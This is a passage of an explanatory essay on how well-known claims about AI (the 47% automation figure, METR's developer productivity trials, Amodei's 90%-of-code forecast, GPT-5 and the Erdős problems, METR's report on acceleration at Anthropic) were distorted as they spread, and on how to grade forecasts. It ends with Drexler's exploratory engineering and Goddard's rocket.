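Frey and Osborne called the score a "probability of computerisation", but the model had learned to predict labels that people had assigned. In tests on occupations held back from training, it ranked an occupation labelled 1 above one labelled 0 about nine times in ten. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but they could still be wrong about what machines can do. The 47% figure is also not the expected share of jobs that computers could do. If the scores are treated as real probabilities, that share could be anywhere from about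 39% to 70%, depending on where the scores fall within the high, medium and low groups.

"The Future of Employment" mainly estimated which jobs could be automated. It described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and said it made no attempt to forecast how the mix of jobs would change. But on the same page it called its scale "a rough timeline" and said that most transport workers and the bulk of office support workers were likely to be replaced. A reader could fairly take that as a forecast.

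Many people took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) write in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that the figure stoked fears of mass unemployment because people confused what machines could do with the jobs that workers would actually lose. Even careful summaries made the time frame sound more certain. A press article reposted by the Center for Jobs kept the "could" but dropped the "perhaps", and Arntz and her colleagues give the period as "within the next 10 to 20 years".

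Arntz and her colleagues also objected to the method, because machines usually take over particular tasks rather than whole occupations. Frey and Osborne's model gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 98%, yet only 24% of them do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople scored 92%, and only 4% of them work that way. Arntz's team used a survey in which workers described their tasks, estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks, and gave each worker a new score. Only 9% of American workers now scored above 70%.

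Like the 47%, the 9% is an estimate built on Frey and Osborne's scores, not a measurement of what machines can do. It also depends heavily on the 70% cut-off for high risk. The new method moved scores towards the middle of the scale, and a worker whose score falls from 72% to 69% leaves the high-risk group despite almost no change in risk. A later OECD study, described in the Center for Jobs article, put 14% of jobs in 32 countries above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%, so a 50% cut-off would have given 46%. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) reported that, with everything else held equal, considering tasks lowers the American figure from 38% to 9%. About a quarter of the gap between 47% and 9% therefore seems to come from other differences between the two studies.

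Thirteen years after Frey and Osborne's paper, AI has not yet had large effects on employment, as Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Arntz and her colleagues had given three reasons to expect fewer job losses than the scores suggest: companies adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs. The slogan looks badly overstated, although the two decades are not yet over. But Frey and Osborne may have overestimated creativity as a barrier to automation. They thought computers were unlikely to take over occupations requiring creative intelligence within a decade or two, yet by 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics, although mathematicians still have jobs.

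### "AI slows programmers"

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon graph, also produced the statistic that sceptics of AI coding tools like best. It comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

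Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The researchers fixed the tasks in advance, so longer code or work split into smaller pieces couldn't make developers using AI look more productive, as it could in several earlier studies.

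The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing 246 tasks they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been tiny, but even the low end is far from a 20% saving. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down.

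Becker and his colleagues said the trial did not rule out that AI tools were useful in other realistic settings, that later models would speed up these same developers, or that better ways of using the existing models would help. They found signs that the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown, and said their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Within the trial, four of the 16 developers worked faster with AI. One of them, Quentin Anthony, cut his time by 38%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025).

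Some newspapers kept the most important qualifier. The Annapurna Express in Nepal ran a Reuters story as *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds*. ITPro put "actually slowing developers down" in the headline of *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* and left METR's caveat for the article. A year later, Sina ran *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which means "AI coding cuts developers' efficiency by 19%". The headline doesn't specify which developers or which year's AI. Its figure is also slightly wrong, since taking 19% longer reduces the work done per hour by 16%.

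METR had expected people to overgeneralise. Its staff considered basing the main chart's title on the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which was the more robust finding (METR, 2025). They kept the slowdown in the title because they had measured it, and because playing it down would have misled people if METR's own view of AI progress was too optimistic. They added as much context to the title and subtitle as they could.

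By the time of the Sina headline, METR had published new results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). They came from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

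Both intervals include zero, but METR was more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take the developer twenty.

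This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest, saving her 25% of her time overall. If she leaves half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 17%. METR therefore believed that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

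People quickly misreported this too. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, found posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reported that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less. METR itself was bolder in its short progress report than in the full post, writing that the new data "suggests" that recent models cause "material acceleration" before explaining why the method had become unreliable.

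Other evidence also suggests a gain, though its size is uncertain. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answers to three differently worded questions implied that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. But developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust self-reports. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead used work records from 718 companies and found that AI tools made programmers more productive at coding, but that part of the gain never reached the finished software. With AI agents, this was because colleagues spent longer reviewing the code and sent it back for changes more often.

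### "AI will write 90% of the code"

The next claim, unlike METR's figure, was a forecast with a deadline. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the world was not far from AI writing 90% of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, adding that AI might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He presented this as what Anthropic was finding but gave no figures.

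He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions. Without that part, people can easily mistake his claim for a forecast that 90% of programmers will soon be out of work. He did expect AI to take over the remaining tasks eventually, but gave no date.

The deadline passed in September 2025, and whether the forecast failed depends on what Amodei meant by "the code". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed, which is right if he meant all the code in the world. Five months after the deadline, METR estimated that about 4% of code submissions on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, came from Anthropic's own coding agent. Including other AI tools, and AI-written code that people submitted under their own names, would raise the total, but it is hard to see how it could come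 near 90%.

In October 2025 Amodei defended the forecast, saying it was already true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. This is a much narrower claim than the one he made in March, when he did not mention this condition. One would expect AI to write the most code at an AI company and its keenest customers.

In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, 18 months after Amodei's forecast and a year after its deadline. The filing shows that he was right about where his own company was heading, but a figure for September 2026 can't show whether it got there on time.

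A 90% share of code written by AI also sounds more like the replacement of programmers than it is. Kwa (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If they had kept writing as much as before and AI had written the rest, AI's share would have been seven-eighths, or 88%. Kwa points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. He calculates that, if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He says that others at METR disagree.

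The filing also reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude's share was only just over 90%, the remaining code would still be about four and a half times an engineer's total daily output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing that much more code themselves, so either Claude's share is closer to 98%, or the rest includes a lot of code that nobody wrote by hand.

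### "GPT-5 solved open Erdős problems", then "AI only searches"

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which have been solved. When Bloom lists a problem as open, he means that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. In October 2025 two researchers used thousands of queries to OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for such papers, and found published solutions to ten problems Bloom had listed as open.

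Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had described an earlier find of this kind accurately, writing that GPT-5 had solved a problem by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years before. But Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, when they had only been listed as open. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post.

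Finding a forgotten proof is useful, especially in a literature too large for anyone to read. A mathematician who understood that GPT-5 had done this would have used it to check whether a problem was really open. Believing Weil's version might have led them to ask it for new proofs instead and be disappointed.

The embarrassment encouraged the opposite slogan, that AI can only look up what people have already worked out. This was true of GPT-5 and those ten problems, but the slogan extended it to all models, including later ones. Some careful observers held a milder version of it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls that in 2025 he didn't think language models were particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He writes that this is "clearly no longer the case", because they can now solve important open problems in mathematics.

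Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. Hardly anyone had expected AI to do this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that it would happen much sooner, Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

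The result was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

djbinder also tested a weaker version of the claim that AI only searches, which is that it mainly finds counterexamples, where a computer can try many possibilities and check each one. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had achieved over the past decade.

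### Hype or dismissal

| What the evidence or speaker supported | Slogan | Direction of error | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% of US employment was in occupations that a model scored as highly automatable | 47% of jobs will go | Hype | No large effect on employment so far |
| 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI | AI slows programmers | Dismissal | AI probably speeds them up, by an uncertain amount |
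| Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months | AI will write 90% of the code by autumn 2025 | Hype, already in the original | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |
| GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open | GPT-5 solved ten open problems | Hype | Weil deleted the claim within days |
| The same | AI only searches | Dismissal | AI has solved many famous open problems |

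Three of the five slogans erred towards hype, but they are included here because they became famous, so they can't show which kind of error is more common. Todd took a more systematic approach, comparing forecasts with what happened over 18 months, and found that most groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would take six months, it took between six and 18.

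Todd also criticised his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd says he gave too little weight to the possibility that the faster progress since 2024 would continue.

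Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey about several benchmarks and found that the median forecasts were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, whereas the forecasts of Todd and most of the people he scored were far too low. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the survey's median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

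AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd more directly. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and graded four as missed, all because progress was slower than predicted. One was Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, which tend to come from company leaders and celebrities. It also counts a forecast as missed whether it comes true a month late or never.

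The accuracy of a forecast depends on its subject as well as on who made it. Most of the underestimates that Todd found concern test scores, mathematics and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now. Someone who concludes from his title that AI has never been overhyped would be wrong about jobs, and slightly wrong about the company leaders' dates. His rule for those dates fits Amodei's forecast well if we count only Anthropic's own code. Eighteen months from March 2025 is September 2026, and the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code that month.

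## How can a circulating claim be checked against its source?

Anyone who looked up the original claims about jobs, programmers and Erdős problems could have found the errors in most of those slogans. The check has five steps:

1. Find the first statement of the claim, in the words of whoever made it.
2. Write down what quantity it concerns, which people, systems or tasks it covers, its conditions, how certain its authors were, and what kind of claim it is (a measurement, a guess, a conditional forecast and so on).
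3. Write down the same things for the version in circulation.
4. Mark each difference as a harmless shortening, a distortion or a further inference.
5. Judge each inference by its own premises.

A shortening is harmless if people who rely on it would act as they would after reading the original. A distortion could make them act differently, because it credits the authors with something they didn't claim. An inference is a new claim that somebody draws from the original using extra assumptions. It can be false even if the original is true, and pointing out that the authors never said it doesn't refute it. Reporting an inference as the authors' own finding is a distortion, even if the inference is a good one.

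The report METR published on 5 November 2026 is a good case to practise on. Within three weeks, people had shortened it, misdescribed it, built forecasts on it and attacked those forecasts.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) attributes this conclusion to "most METR staff who worked on the assessment", so it is a judgement that draws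 on measurements.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. At that rate, one year would bring as much progress as nearly two years did before. Several other figures appear alongside the 1.9, and they mean different things.

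| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The estimates METR got by analysing the index in other ways |
| 1.4 | The estimate when METR included models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 | Overall rates that would not have surprised METR |

METR also guessed that most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, was due to AI. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused it.

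Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore check a news story against METR's conclusions, but they can't fully check the conclusions. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team received a job offer from the company before or during the work and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's contribution.

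### Shortened or distorted

On the day METR published the report, AP (2026) summarised it in one sentence, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", according to an independent monitoring group.

| | METR | AP's summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Rate at which capabilities improve | How quickly Anthropic develops its systems | Vaguer, but mostly harmless |
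| Scope | Well-specified tasks | AI systems in general | Distortion |
| Baseline | March 2024 to October 2025 | A year ago | Harmless |
| Certainty | Likely, with high uncertainty | No stated doubt | Distortion |
| Cause | Perhaps 80% AI | Not mentioned | Harmless |

Neither distortion matters much to someone who only wants to know whether AI development has sped up. Omitting the scope would matter to an employer who wants AI for messy work that is hard to grade, because METR is uncertain how these scores relate to wider ability. Omitting the uncertainty would matter to a regulator whose rules took effect when progress doubled.

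Even a headline can keep the important qualifiers. The EconoTimes headline *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the measure, the amount and the starting date. It omits the confidence interval, but few readers would act differently if it were included, and the line underneath mentions substantial uncertainty about METR's broader estimate.

Careful readers also made small errors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave METR's overall estimate as twice the old rate, with a "CI" of about 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) "CI" normally means a confidence interval, which is calculated from data, but METR had written only that it would not be surprised by a figure near either end. A reader who sees "CI" could think that METR's data had nearly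 ruled out 1.2, when one of METR's own analyses of the index gave 1.1.

Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities includes a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Her inference assumes that progress on well-specified tasks can stand in for overall progress, and that the true rate is not much below METR's central estimate. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and she wrote that her opinions did not represent METR. Mowshowitz quotes her conclusion with "(METR)" after her name, which could lead readers to mistake it for the organisation's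 finding.

A company can also create a false impression with a statement that is probably true. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version of the document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" was defensible. But someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

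### From twice as fast to superintelligence

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of such a system before 2029 at 50%. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest reason for the change.

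They began by estimating how much AI alone had sped up progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the index's rate, a simple calculation gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

which agrees with their figure of 1.7. But the range that would not have surprised METR is wide. With a total speed-up of 1.3 the result is 1.24, and with a total of 3 it is 2.6.

They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

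| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
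| Run their full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date and depends heavily on the 1.7 speed-up estimate. Before METR's report, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland and his colleagues mostly attributed the mismatch to the model and looked for what it left out, but someone who trusted the model more could conclude that METR's estimate was too high. Most of the evidence that might settle this is in the redacted part of the report.

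The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. At the lower end of that range, such AI is more likely to arrive later or not at all.

Their own title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", made a stronger claim. It replaces "likely" with "looks like" and "will", and leaves out the condition about a slowdown. It also changes the event, because an intelligence explosion is what might follow once AI can do all AI research. A week and a half later, a critic gave the 35–65% range correctly and then added, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." That sentence turns a chance that may be below one half into a prediction. It also equates AI that is better than top experts with superintelligence, which usually means AI that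 is much better than they are. Readers of his post can see the exact numbers just above that sentence, but anyone who quotes it alone will spread a distortion.

A claim of superintelligence in 2027 rests on more than METR's report, so we can't dismiss it as a garbled version of that report. To get from the report to the claim, we need separate evidence for each of three premises: that AI caused most of the speed-up, that the faster pace will continue, and that a system able to do AI research can soon learn to do everything else.

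### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli made this criticism in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he became less comfortable with it after more thought and new evidence.

Tadepalli doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but he points out that it did not rule out an increase in the computing power used for experiments. Researchers need that computing power to test their ideas, so if AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a good reason to give them more of it. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if nothing else changed. That is about a quarter of the increase METR estimated, but METR's guess that AI caused 80% of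 the increase leaves only a fifth for all other causes.

In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that AI's share falls below 50% after accounting for extra experimental compute. His argument relies on what a sensible company would do, not on figures for how much computing power Anthropic's researchers received. The split also depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with the resulting progress. Separating the effects of AI and compute still helps with forecasting, because a company can run short of chips or money while its AI models keep improving.

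This objection weakens the full model more than the straight-line methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste, for example, only requires the trend to continue, whether or not AI caused it. The trend would be harder to sustain if it depended on buying computers at an ever faster rate.

Tadepalli also distrusts the staff's reports of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and in October the reported speedup reached 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra gave it more weight because it was close to her own calculation that AI would have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double overall progress.

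In his explainer, Tadepalli showed that a sevenfold speed-up would be enough to explain most of the acceleration. He now thinks a speed-up that large is implausible. By his calculation, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up the best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli says that, on the same assumptions, this implies AI makes a researcher only about 1.3 times as fast.

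The OpenAI survey is a useful check on the polls, but it measures something different. Its researchers compared the best models with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable assistant, so AI's total effect must be larger than 1.3. They also work for a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher, but not by much.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, has a similar limitation. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a script for training a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. For Fable 5 to make people 12 times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 would already have to make them 6.7 times as fast. The experiment didn't test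 this because it had no group working without AI, and it covered only one task.

Tadepalli notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Anyone who accepts all of METR's conclusions still needs a further argument to extend them to other kinds of work. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time think that progress will stall after AI research is automated, for example because data on other kinds of work are hard to collect. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate.

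Some supporters of early dates had already separated these steps. Ten days before Tadepalli's post, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that the report was strong evidence that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. He argued that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power, and that this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. He thought a shortage could still slow progress later. His argument assumes that AI labour caused the doubling, which Tadepalli disputes.

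Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's newest models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic on public tests, although he says DeepMind has automated its research much less than METR suggests Anthropic has. If AI assistance were already decisive, he would have expected DeepMind to fall behind. He concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may have better unreleased models.

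The claim that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks fairly describes METR's view. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a reasonable inference, but it depends on a disputed premise about what caused the speed-up. The forecast of superintelligence in 2027 also requires a premise that METR didn't investigate.

### Grading forecasters

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be easy to misgrade in January 2028 unless someone settles the terms beforehand. A fair record needs the exact words, the publication date, any condition, the stated probability and a test for whether the event has happened. If companies deliberately slow down, the forecast should count as void rather than failed, which could easily matter because the forecasters were urging companies to pause. The test will also be difficult to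 apply, because their definition depends on whether a company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI, and a company may never face that choice.

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts that give probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. If AI better than top experts has not arrived by 2028, someone who gave it a 35% chance would score 0.12, and someone who gave it 65% would score 0.42. If it has arrived, the scores are reversed. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so a grader needs many predictions and a fair way to choose them.

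In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer and blogger Dan Luu tried to grade the predictions of Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. Luu had seen a Reddit post listing Zitron's failures, but it appeared in a forum for people who favour faster AI progress, and he suspected that its author might have picked the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that favoured neither correct nor incorrect ones, then checked the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread or that nobody could prove wrong, and did not grade claims about the past or present.

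One failed prediction the Reddit post attributed to Zitron was that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had actually predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the full prediction came true.

Luu didn't give Zitron a point for it either. OpenAI expected to spend more than it earned, so it would almost certainly have to raise money or fail. Predictions like this can make a poor record look excellent. Suppose a forecaster makes ten real predictions at 90% confidence and only five come true. Her Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%. If she adds 90 near-certainties at 99.9% and they all come true, her score falls to 0.04, although she has shown no more insight.

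Other predictions were easier to grade. Google had forecast 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. Quoting his exact words matters because Luu found that Zitron's defenders often denied he had made the predictions that failed.

Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about nearly everything that could be graded by then. But Luu is less careful in places. One of his headings is "Meta, Google, and Microsoft are dying". In the 2024 talk he quotes, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that none of the large technology companies really knew how to grow any more. The heading drops "kind of" and applies "dying" to all three companies. The claim that a company is dying is also hard to test because it has no deadline, as Luu partly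 admits. The claim about growth is easier to test, and it was wrong. In 2025, revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 17% at Microsoft.

He also infers Zitron's confidence from Zitron's tone, and would put some of the predictions at 99.9999% or more, though Zitron didn't give those numbers. Turning angry exaggeration into a probability makes the score depend on how literally the grader takes an insult, even if the exaggeration may be a good reason to trust a writer less. It would be fairer to count such predictions as simply right or wrong, and to use the Brier score only for forecasters who state their odds.

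Luu disclosed his own views. He had earlier graded well-known futurists, most of whom had been too optimistic about technology, and found them generally wrong too. He expected his post to contain errors. ChatGPT and Claude had checked it before publication, but he later changed one entry when a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. Luu thought it would be better for several people to grade the predictions independently, but doubted that anyone would want to put in the effort.

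## How can an ambitious technology be assessed before anyone can build it?

A technology that nobody can build yet is harder to judge than a forecast with a deadline, because there is nothing to test and there may not be for decades. Drexler's method for such cases, exploratory engineering, uses established science to find a lower bound on what a technology could do.

### Designing what nobody can build yet

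In a passage reprinted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler compares exploratory engineering to the first phase of ordinary engineering, when designers work out a concept. Ordinary engineers then build a prototype, which exposes their mistakes. Exploratory engineers can't build one, so they need designs that are unlikely to contain mistakes.

One way to assess a technology before anyone can build it is to use only well-established science. *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, by Drexler's sometime co-author Phoenix, quotes an appendix to *Nanosystems* that explains this rule. Drexler rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics, and any that would need a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. The limit on materials probably excludes some devices that would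 work, but he isn't trying to find them all.

For the same reason, a clumsy design that is easy to analyse is better than an elegant one that depends on subtle effects. The designer also leaves wide margins. If a beam has to carry one ton and the calculation says it can carry five, the beam will still hold even if the calculation is off by a factor of three. In a later book, excerpted on the blog Farnam Street, Drexler says that well-understood parts, design margins and a modular layout that lets engineers calculate or test each part separately make a whole system predictable.

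The result is a lower bound. If a clumsy crane could lift a ton, the best possible crane can lift at least a ton, and we don't need to know what the best crane looks like.

Drexler also points out that alternatives mean different things in science and engineering. If biologists have three rival theories of an animal's ancestry, at least two are wrong. If engineers have three designs for a machine, all three might work. Freitas and Merkle consider this variety of possible designs the most important reason to believe that molecular assemblers are feasible. Suppose there are five designs, each with a 30% chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is

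1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

But Richard Jones doubted that tiny diamond surfaces would keep their shape. If all five designs need them to, they could all fail together, so having five may be little better than having one.

Supporters of the method can list successes. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Alan Turing, who described what computers could and couldn't do several years before anyone built one. They also cite Richard Feynman, who argued in 1959 that the laws of physics allow someone to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists fitted the Hebrew Bible into a smaller space than that. Drexler designed solar sails, which sunlight pushes through space, long before anyone could make them. McCray (2015), in *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, noted that the Planetary Society was about to test one in orbit.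 These examples show that the method can work, but not how often it fails, because people rarely list the designs that came to nothing.

### Goddard's rocket

The rocket is the best example. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, Goddard (1919) wanted to send instruments higher than the roughly 20 miles that balloons could reach. He first measured ordinary powder rockets and found that they turned only 2% of the powder's energy into motion of the exhaust gas, which left at about 1,000 feet per second. He raised the efficiency to 64% and the exhaust speed to nearly 8,000 feet per second by burning dense smokeless powder in a strong steel chamber with a smooth, tapered nozzle.

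Exhaust speed matters so much because a rocket has to lift the fuel it will burn later. If we ignore air resistance and gravity, the rocket equation gives

starting mass / final mass = e^(v/c),

where v is the speed the rocket gains, c is the speed of its exhaust and e is about 2.718. A body needs 11.2 kilometres per second at the Earth's surface to escape without any further push.

| Exhaust | Speed (km/s) | Starting mass for each kilogram that escapes |
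|---|---|---|
| Ordinary powder rocket | 0.305 | About 9 million billion kg |
| Goddard's best steel chamber | 2.4 | 106 kg |
| Hydrogen and oxygen in a modern engine | 4.4 | 13 kg |

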